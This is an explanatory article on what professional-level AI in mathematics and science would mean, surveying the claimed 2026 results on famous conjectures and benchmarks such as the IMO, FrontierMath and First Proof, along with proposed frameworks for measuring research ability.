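# Professional-Level AI in Mathematics and Science: What the Milestone Would Mean and How It Could Be Measured

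## Research in mathematics and science, and how AI came to be measured against it

Professional-level AI in mathematics and science means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do the work of a trained researcher in one of those fields. It is a capability milestone, meaning a stated level of ability that observers should be able to recognise once a system reaches it. Claims about this milestone became common in 2025 and 2026, when large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply in text) went from school competition problems to questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most prominent open question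 in mathematics. Whether such results put AI at a professional level depends partly on what professionals do, and they spend very little of their time settling famous questions.

### What researchers do

Proving theorems is the part of a mathematician's job that outsiders know, but other work comes before and after it. Mathematicians first choose a question, judging whether an answer would matter and whether it is within reach. Questions often begin with an unexpected pattern. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues were studying a family of spaces that should come to resemble a certain other space only in an infinite limit. In their examples, the resemblance appeared almost at once. Mathematicians who find such a pattern then guess a general statement that would explain it. Stating the guess exactly can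 require new definitions, some of which turn out more useful than the theorem that prompted them. After proving the theorem, mathematicians do a good deal of explaining in papers, lectures and conversation, because other people can't easily build on a result they don't follow. They also referee one another's papers, usually without pay.

Theoretical physicists also work with equations, but they judge a theory more by experiment than by proof. They have long used the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, physicists trust the theory because its predictions match measurements with extraordinary accuracy, whereas mathematicians still wanted a proof that it is consistent without any simplifying approximations. A theorist's skill lies in deciding which effects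 to ignore, modelling the rest, approximating where no exact solution is available, and deriving a number that an experiment could prove wrong.

An experimental scientist has to measure the corresponding number, which means designing apparatus, ruling out faulty instruments and impure samples, estimating the uncertainty, and then repeating the experiment. Much of the time is spent waiting for cells to grow or for a turn on a shared machine. No computer can check the result line by line as it can check a proof, which is probably a good part of why the headline AI results of 2026 came from mathematics.

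### Problems, proofs and tests

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved by valid steps from accepted starting points. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* defines a conjecture as a statement that mathematicians think is true but that nobody has conclusively proved or disproved. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, but confirming cases prove it only if they cover every possibility. For example, the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which functions have an inverse, is still open even though computations have established it for all polynomials up to degree 100.

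An open problem is a precisely stated question whose answer nobody has established, as far as anyone knows. A problem that looks open may already have been solved in a little-read journal. Quanta Magazine reports that some of the early value of language models to mathematicians came from finding forgotten proofs in obscure references.

Open problems also vary widely in importance. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of them, sometimes offering a small cash prize. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a public website, the Erdős problem list, which catalogues more than a thousand of these questions and records which have been answered. Some are famous, while others have had almost no attention since Erdős wrote them down, so "solved an Erdős problem" can describe anything from a major discovery to an afternoon's work. Plenty of respectable research falls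 between these extremes. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open since 1983. He told Quanta Magazine, "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution."

The Millennium Prize Problems are at the far end of the scale. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, presented seven of them in Paris in 2000 and offered $1 million for each:

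- the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers
- the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down
- Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, about the mathematical footing of particle physics
- P versus NP, about whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of solution
- the Hodge conjecture, in geometry
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about the solutions of certain equations
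- the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional shapes

Grigori Perelman proved the last of these in the early 2000s and declined the money. The other six were still open at the start of 2026. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* sets out. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the principles behind those rules as "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

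Acceptance of a new result usually begins with peer review. A journal editor sends the paper to one or more specialists, who judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. For a long proof this can take years, and errors still get through the first readings. Two well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each claimed a proof of the Jacobian conjecture before others found subtle mistakes. Specialisation makes the referee's job harder. According to *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, experts in one branch of mathematics can often barely follow the abstracts of papers in another, and fewer than a dozen people work in some research areas.

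A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most important one here is Lean, which has a large shared library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Translating an ordinary statement or proof into such a language is called formalisation. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal (the most prestigious prize in mathematics), asked the people who do this work to check one of his proofs, because no one else knew his subject well enough to vouch for it. They needed half a year to confirm it. The labour put many mathematicians off. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalising a single page of a textbook proof could take days or even weeks, with all the necessary concepts already in the computer. Language models have made formalisation much faster, and the code for the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines.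 A checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask, so experts have to compare the two.

AI developers brought a different tradition of testing, based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A benchmark score measures the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or cooperating copies. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an elaborate harness that has the Gemini model write computer programs for a problem, then evolves them over many rounds in search of a better solution. The same model with one attempt and no harness is a much more modest system, so a report that "the AI" solved something is incomplete unless it describes the harness. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) tried to work out what harness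 was behind a large batch of results that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in October 2026. From the company's figures, they estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, too little for the swarms of 10,000 cooperating agents used in earlier work.

### How the yardstick moved

The comparison with mathematicians is nearly as old as AI research. In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's program, the Logic Theorist, could prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Encouraged by this, Simon and Newell made several forecasts in their 1958 paper "Heuristic Problem Solving", including that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

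Both forecasts missed the deadline. The chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The forecast about a mathematical theorem is harder to date. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem in 1976, but they had designed the argument and the machine worked through its many cases. Twenty years later, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, with no human help on the steps. That theorem was certainly new, but mathematicians could argue indefinitely about whether it was important, since Simon and Newell hadn't said what would count as important.

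The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) became the most visible benchmark for language models. In this annual contest, some of the world's best secondary-school students face six problems over two days. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and in July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon. But Olympiad problems have known answers, unlike research questions, so the scores did not show how well the models would do as researchers.

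A test closer to research followed in February 2026, when the organisers of First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had picked the questions because they were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. Quanta Magazine reports that the models, with varying amounts of human help, succeeded on more than half. From May, the comparison shifted to unsolved problems. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) quotes this statement and Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had drawn on news of his unpublished work. OpenAI denied the allegation.

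### The main results of 2026

News reports use "solved" for results at very different stages of checking. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a short formula, and mathematicians including Terence Tao reviewed and confirmed it, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) points to further research that the earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture has already inspired. The Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to read through, so its acceptance depends on several independent checking programs. After those checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

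OpenAI asked five physicists to oversee the release of its Yang–Mills proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say their main task was to check that the definitions in the Lean code match the standard ones. The Navier–Stokes solution has less support. Humans have not yet verified it with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report from early December. OpenAI's October manuscripts vary the most in quality. Experts found impressive work among them but also errors and unreadable text, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarizes *Financial Times* reporting.

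Announcements continued into December. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* covers Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* covers an OpenAI paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) describes the newest result, a proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger conjecture, which is about covering a solid with smaller copies of itself. The same article counts the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes as two Millennium problems that AI has already solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute is more careful, and its statement of 4 December still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes.

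| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture: disproof | Unreleased OpenAI model | Published; further research builds on it | OpenAI, NDTV |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture: counterexample | Claude Fable 5 | Confirmed; two-dimensional case open | NDTV, SciTechDaily |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes: claimed breakdown of the equations | OpenAI model | Human verification incomplete | Howlett, UA.News |
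| 6 October | OpenAI's manuscripts on about 370 open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mixed; 42% had complete Lean proofs at release | Leech and colleagues, Vedomosti |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills existence: proof | Unreleased OpenAI model | Physicists' committee satisfied on 10 November; mass gap open | Mint |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis: proof | Unreleased Claude model | Computer-checked by 21 November; prize undecided | Mint, UA.News |
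| 24 November | Matrix multiplication: claimed exact exponent of 9/4 | OpenAI model | Lean proof covers part; confirmation pending | Fakti.bg |
| Late November | Valiant's conjecture: claimed proof | Claude | 70-page paper available | Globes |
| Reported in December | Hadwiger conjecture in three dimensions: proof | Gemini 4 Carbon | Formalised in Lean by a second Gemini-based system | Nakanune.ru |

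## What "professional level" could mean

A claim that AI has reached "professional level" in mathematics usually omits the details needed to check it. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay that grew out of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, supplies a template for such claims, in which "some AI tools" will soon be able to accomplish "some research-level mathematical tasks". Each "some" is a blank to fill in, and there are six more for the date, the expense, the human supervision, the fields of mathematics, the success rate, and the correctness and quality of the work. Tao writes that mathematicians can carry on much as before if even the weakest versions of the claim are false, but that the strongest would make it very hard to keep their present culture unchanged.

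### What each blank changes

A claim with no deadline can never be proved wrong, because its supporters can always ask for another year. "AI tools" may mean a chatbot available by subscription, or an unreleased model in a harness that runs thousands of copies. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Cost can be measured per attempt or per success, and the cost per success includes the failed attempts. Human supervision can range from typing in the question to steering the system for weeks, and some researchers describe it with a separate scale of autonomy.

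"Tasks" covers enormous differences in difficulty. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, puts an "ocean" between a technical lemma (a small intermediate result within a proof) and a serious paper, and another between a serious paper and a breakthrough. The length of the task matters too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison on AI-engineering tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts under a two-hour limit. With 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one. Those agents are long out of date, but either result alone would have given a misleading picture of them.

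The success rate is the detail outsiders can least often determine. Tao complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and that they often don't disclose the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. As for quality, a proof can be correct but poorly written. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivialities and rush through the new idea.

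The second round of First Proof, the test built from unpublished research questions, shows how a careful study can specify what "professional level" leaves open. The organisers tested four AI systems, using models that the public could access on 28 May 2026. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). A solution passed only if it was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. That score pools all four systems, so it is only an upper limit for any one of them.

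### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a company runs an unreleased system on 500 open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, at a cost of $2,000 per problem. Its staff mathematicians choose the problems and check the answers. The system solves 20 of them, with proofs that Lean accepts and that outside experts find almost unreadable. The company also tries 100 problems in algebraic geometry, and the system solves none. Here are two ways of filling in Tao's template for this system:

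| Blank | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Today | Today |
| AI tools | The unreleased system | The unreleased system |
| Expense | Up to $1 million in total | At most $10,000 per solved problem |
| Supervision | Staff choose problems and check answers | None after someone types in the problem |
| Tasks | Open problems | Open problems |
| Fields | Combinatorics | Every main branch of mathematics |
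| Success rate | At least 3% | At least 50% |
| Quality | Lean accepts the proof | A journal would print it without rewriting |
| Verdict | True | False |

A headline could describe either version as "AI can solve open problems in mathematics". The combinatorics run had a success rate of 4% and cost $50,000 per solution, so Version B fails on cost alone, whatever the results in algebraic geometry. Two people could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it "can do research mathematics".

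### Four readings

People who say "professional level" rarely fill in all eight blanks. They usually have one of these ideas in mind:

- **Sampled tasks:** the system does at least as well as the median working professional on tasks drawn at random from professional work.
- **Whole job:** the system can do everything that the professional does.
- **Career result:** the system has produced one result that would make a human's career.
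- **Equal cost:** an employer could replace a professional with the system for the same money and lose nothing.

The sampled-task reading is the closest to an ordinary experiment, but specialisation makes it hard to choose the right comparison group. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that the number of people who understand the words in a typical problem statement is "like ten". The median member of the profession would therefore score close to zero on a randomly chosen research problem, and a system could match that score without solving anything. A fair version compares the system with specialists in the problem's field. First Proof comes close, because each contributor had already solved the problem they submitted, but it samples only one kind of work.

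The whole-job reading is much more demanding, and people don't always agree on what the job includes. In an older set of interviews with leading mathematicians, Epoch AI described full automation as AI discovering and proving new theorems without human oversight. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, expected that AI would eventually do everything a human mathematician does. A system could meet Epoch AI's description without refereeing a paper or teaching a student.

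A career-making result is the easiest of the four to recognise, and the headlines of 2026 were about such results. But a test that required one would exclude most professional mathematicians, who never settle a famous conjecture. The test would also be too weak, because one success is little evidence that the system could do it again. When Litt bet on whether AI would write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, he insisted on regular production, so that a single odd counterexample to a major conjecture wouldn't count.

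Litt's bet also included a price of about $100,000 per paper, a rough estimate of what a human-written *Annals* paper costs. Junior researchers are cheaper. One advertisement on the blog aggregator Planet Musings offers a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford £47,665–52,430 a year, a little over £200 per working day. At First Proof's prices, the computing for one problem costs about as much as that researcher earns in anywhere from an hour or two to a few days. This comparison omits the employer's overheads, which would add to the researcher's cost, and the 30 graders, who would add to the AI's cost and probably matter more. On the equal-cost reading, a system can become "professional" without improving if computing gets cheaper.

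### Which professional?

New PhDs, tenured researchers and prize winners are all professionals, but their abilities differ widely. Bessis warns against reading much into "PhD-level research", because PhD students are students, and a reasonable adviser gives them problems with accessible strategies. An established researcher has to find such problems without an adviser. A prize winner has usually done something that other established researchers tried and failed to do.

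Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) defines performance levels by percentile instead of job title. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is as capable as people in all areas.) In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as its example of a narrow Virtuoso.

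These bands are clearer than "professional level", but they depend on who counts as a skilled adult. If the group is everyone with a mathematics degree, a new PhD might already be an Expert. If it is 10,000 active researchers, the top 1,000 are above the 90th percentile and the top 100 are above the 99th, which is more people than have ever won the Fields Medal. A specialism with ten members is too small for a 99th percentile to be meaningful. The split between narrow and general is also crude, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a proposal to replace it with five degrees of generality. The original scheme would classify a system that could handle every branch of mathematics and nothing else as narrow, although mathematicians would consider it very broad.

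Newer frameworks don't settle what "professional level" means in mathematics. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares them with a "well-educated adult". Both choices make sense for measuring general intelligence, but few such adults could do any research mathematics, so comparing a system with them couldn't show whether it was at the level of a promising PhD student or a Fields medallist.

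### Jagged ability

A single level is most informative when abilities rise together. Burnell and colleagues replace it with a profile of separate scores because AI systems have jagged ability, exceeding experts at some tasks and failing at others that experts find easy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and describes an experiment on one possible cause. The researchers built a task whose answers depend on a known intermediate calculation, then trained networks on the final task alone. The networks learned the intermediate calculation unevenly, and the gaps explained some but not all of their failures on the final task.

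Unevenness matters more when users can't predict it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. People have weaknesses too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that competent adults can compensate for them. For example, a student who procrastinates may work harder after a bad mark.

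Litt argues that jaggedness is normal among research mathematicians too. Contest problems call for a limited set of techniques, but research doesn't, and mathematicians specialise in different parts of a very large field. Litt says that some mathematicians are much better than he is overall, yet probably couldn't have proved his theorems in the same amount of time. He suggests thinking of a model as another mathematician, very good at certain problems and bad at others. The few leading models also tend to solve the same problems, whereas people have collectively solved every problem on the benchmarks. So a model that wrote an *Annals* paper wouldn't necessarily be better than humans across mathematics. Litt had intended his bet as a proxy for that broader superiority, but now considers it a very poor proxy.

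Litt gave this interview before the main results of 2026, and some of his examples are now out of date. He described the models as weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. Since then, Claude has found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, and has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory. The Jacobian counterexample is a formula, so it may fit his remark that models were strongest where writing code helps. His general argument still holds, because success in two areas doesn't guarantee success in a third, but models may soon improve in the areas where they are weak.

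Litt also explains why an impressive result is better evidence about a person than about a model. A person who needs an unfamiliar fact partway through a proof often has to discover it, which takes a lot of reasoning, while a model that has absorbed the literature may recall it. We can usually assume that a human who proves a famous conjecture can do a mathematician's routine work, but we can't assume this about an AI system.

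A system that proves a famous conjecture but can't reliably mark homework or cite real papers would pass the career-result reading and fail the whole-job reading. It would probably fail the sampled-task reading too, since famous conjectures would make up almost none of the sample. Whether it passes the equal-cost reading depends on the employer. An institute that wants one particular theorem might find the system a bargain, while a department with 200 first-year students couldn't use it. A solid but unremarkable mathematician would pass the sampled-task and whole-job readings and fail the career-result one. Real systems have shown some of the same unevenness, as in OpenAI's October manuscripts.

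### Testing the rest of the job

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, proposes 19 tests in her slides, *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, each with its own judges. The tests cover far more than proving theorems. She expects some to be harder than others for any one system, as they are for human mathematicians. The last column below is an interpretation of what a pass would show.

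| Test | What the system must do | Judges | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Send a computation to suitable software and show the code and result | A developer of the software | It can use a mathematician's tools |
| Example generation | Give examples of a definition, with references, for a stated audience | Authors of the cited textbooks | It can connect an abstract idea to standard cases |
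| Grading | Find and explain every mistake in a class's homework, with no false alarms | Students, teaching assistants and instructor | It can check routine work reliably |
| Reading comprehension | Summarise a recent paper with no false statements or major omissions | The paper's authors | It can follow current research |
| Communication | Identify the main step of a proof | The proof's authors or a textbook author | It can tell the key idea from routine detail |
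| Literature search | Rank relevant papers and books without inventing any | Their authors, plus an online forum | It knows what others have done |
| Translation | Translate a text while keeping technical terms right | Author of a related text or a bilingual expert | It knows how specialists use words |
| Counterexample and discovery (two tests) | Help a human team find a counterexample or a pattern that leads to a published paper | Co-authors and journal editors | It can search usefully under direction |
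| Collaborator | Contribute an interesting idea that isn't common knowledge to a published paper | Co-authors and journal editors | It can tell experts something new |
| Problem solving | Solve unreleased contest problems with no false claims | Contest judges and, where possible, a proof assistant | It can apply known techniques to new problems |
| Library search and formalisation (five tests) | Find, write or explain formal definitions, statements and proofs | Mainly library maintainers, source authors and a proof assistant | It can move between ordinary and formal mathematics |
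| Original proof and original theorem (two tests) | Formalise a new proof, or a new statement and its proof | Proof assistant, library maintainers, journal referees and editors | It can add results and, for a theorem, choose what to prove |
| Original definition | Invent a definition, with examples and theorems that use it | The same judges as for an original theorem | It can form a new concept |

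Riehl's choice of judges is sensible, because a smooth summary containing a false statement is much less likely to fool the paper's author than most other readers. Such judges are expensive, though, and co-authors have an interest in their own paper's success. The tests also leave some of Tao's blanks unfilled, since Riehl doesn't set a maximum cost or say how many times a system must pass. Her grading test allows no errors, which is probably a higher standard than most human graders meet.

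Riehl doesn't want to hand over some parts of the job to AI. She is particularly concerned about AI ranking job applicants, refereeing papers (beyond help with reading and literature search), and writing original mathematics. A system might therefore be able to do the whole job but not be allowed to. She also proposes that mathematicians accept an AI-generated proof only when human experts have vetted both a readable text and its formal version, which would be difficult for a proof as long as the Riemann one.

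The main results of 2026 belong mostly in the rows for counterexamples and original proofs. The proofs may well contain useful new definitions, but people had already posed the questions. AI systems have started to pose some questions too. Quanta Magazine reported in April that some algorithms had formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. Riehl's further requirement, that the definition or theorem be interesting to mathematicians, is harder to meet.

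### When the definition is the hard part

Bessis thinks that finding the right concepts is often harder than proving things with them. His main example is Theorem 0.5 in his paper on Garside theory, a branch of algebra. He considers it his second-best result. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. Once the preliminaries were in place, the exact statement was straightforward and the proof took only a few pages. He gives most of the credit to two definitions in the paper, numbered 2.4 and 9.3. He then used Definition 9.3 to prove the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem, and that proof made his reputation.

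Bessis also quotes Peter Scholze, who had a similar experience with a paper on objects called diamonds. It took Scholze months to find the name and two or three more years to write down the correct definition, and he considered this far harder than the proofs.

Bessis argues that mathematicians could once judge one another by their theorems because solving a big conjecture almost always required new concepts. AI makes a proof weaker evidence of new concepts, because a language model can draw on the whole mathematical literature, while a professional has typically read a few hundred papers out of millions. Many problems may be solvable by combining published ideas that nobody has yet put together. Bessis calls this store of unused connections the Overhang and expects it to be "absolutely gigantic". An AI system could use it to prove a famous conjecture without forming any important new concept.

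However, Bessis's own experience partly undermines the idea that concepts are safe from AI. The idea behind Definition 9.3 felt to him like a stroke of genius, but he then found it was essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, a very different area. He acknowledges that a good language model might have noticed the similarity before he knew where his work was going. If the Overhang contains other good definitions, AI could find them much as it finds proofs.

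Mathematicians disagree about how long people will keep an advantage over AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at the July congress. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI worked out technical details. He added that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jacob Tsimerman, another new medallist, thought this kind of redefinition was the problem. He recalled people saying that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never get from contests to research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence at the time was consistent both with AI learning to build theories and with AI hitting a ceiling.

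For Litt, progress would mean an interesting new definition, a question that shows good taste, the beginnings of a theory, or a technique with no real precursor in the literature. Bessis would like a graded scale of mathematical intelligence, similar to the one for self-driving cars. He suggests that a system that aced the next First Proof might reach only level 3 out of 10. He doesn't define the levels, and he accepts that placing a system on the scale would take subjective judgement.

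## Tests whose answers are already known

Marking an exam takes less judgement than placing a system on a scale like the one Bessis wants, because the examiners already have a solution they trust. With an exam, unlike a headline about a famous conjecture, everyone also knows how many problems the system was given.

The 2025 IMO shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the rules. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* gives the company's gold-medal score as 35 points out of 42, and Google DeepMind reported the same. The IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its answers. Tao cautioned on Mastodon that week against comparing such scores with one another or with students' scores unless everyone had followed the same rules. Students work alone in two sessions of four and a half hours. They would do far better with several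 days, teammates, hints from a coach and the right to hand in only their best attempts, and a harness can give a model rough equivalents of all these. People argued about whether a gold-medal score under different rules was the same achievement, though few doubted that the proofs were correct.

### FrontierMath: a program checks the answer

Epoch AI wanted a benchmark that was much harder than a school contest but still needed no human marker. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how the organisation built one with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The problem writers avoided yes-or-no questions, which can be guessed half the time, and made the answers large or complicated enough that a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right.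 Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity, difficulty and shortcuts.

During the test, a model can write and run Python code, look at the results and change its approach before it submits an answer. A script compares that answer with the stored one, and the score is the percentage of matches. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve a problem. None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tried in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems.

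Epoch AI now sorts the problems into four tiers, and keeps unsolved problems in a separate FrontierMath collection. Tiers 1 to 3 run from roughly advanced undergraduate level to early research level. Tier 4, added in July 2025, is harder and closer to research. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

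Those two percentages come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 originally had 50, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected set of 43. Epoch released it on 12 June in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Besiroglu and his co-authors had reported errors in only about one problem in 20 after second reviews of a random sample. Wrong stored answers distort the scores of the best systems most. If a tenth of the stored answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 90%, and a system could score 97% only by matching some of the wrong answers.

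The corrections can't account for the rise, though. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, which is a pessimistic assumption, 29 of the 50 would have been sound. The launch score of 5% is two or three problems, or about 9% of the sound ones. The score would still have risen from about 9% to 97.6% in 14 months.

### First Proof: experts referee the proof

*First Proof* requires a complete proof instead of a final answer. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the first ten questions from their own unpublished research. Most were lemmas from larger works in progress, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, and many weren't important enough to publish on their own. The team tried about 20 candidates on AI models beforehand and kept a question only if the models hadn't found an existing answer. In early February the team published the questions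 and posted encrypted answers online, which committed it to those answers without letting anyone read them before the 13 February deadline.

Nobody formally graded that batch. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Johnson that AI had solved about six to eight of the ten problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* puts the total at six or more, and adds that some proofs were nearly impossible to check and that people had guided some of the models to an unknown extent. For some problems in OpenAI's entry, people at the company also picked the best of a few attempts, and OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

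For the second batch, in May and June, the organisers ran every test themselves. The contributors included Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Richard Schwartz of Brown University. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and a statement, written in advance, about how novel and difficult the problem was. Each system then had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten problems, with no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The editors disguised the systems with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger before sending the 39 solutions to referees.

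Two or three specialists graded each solution "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The first two grades were passes, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. If a proof had a mathematical gap, the specialists were to choose "minor revisions" only if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. A correct, comprehensible proof couldn't fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

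Each of the four systems scored below their pooled total of seven out of ten. ProofCouncil, a harness by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed six problems at a computing cost of $3,186. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, run without a harness, passed five for $117. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran on the same model and passed the same five problems, but cost $4,799, or 41 times as much. Princeton's Momus passed one for about $1,014. Technical faults also affected the scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of repeated server errors, and the Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted part of its run.

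A pass could mean different things. On Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil's proof was flawless, took a different route from the human one and established something slightly stronger along the way. The three contributors had needed four or five weeks, and ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved it for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but missed the contributors' main idea, a connection to a known conjecture. The referees passed the proof as correct and novel.

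A third batch followed in October, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers introduced negative marks to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with an average of at least 0.5 counting as correct, and notes that three of the five systems had web search switched on. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants and their models. They included Siege, a harness from Anthropic, and, for the first time, a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The third-batch passes below come from *From Solvers to Research* (2026), and the intervals are calculated from them.

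| Batch | System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 26–88% |
| Second | UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 19–81% |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | No harness | 5 | 19–81% |
| Second | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0.3–45% |
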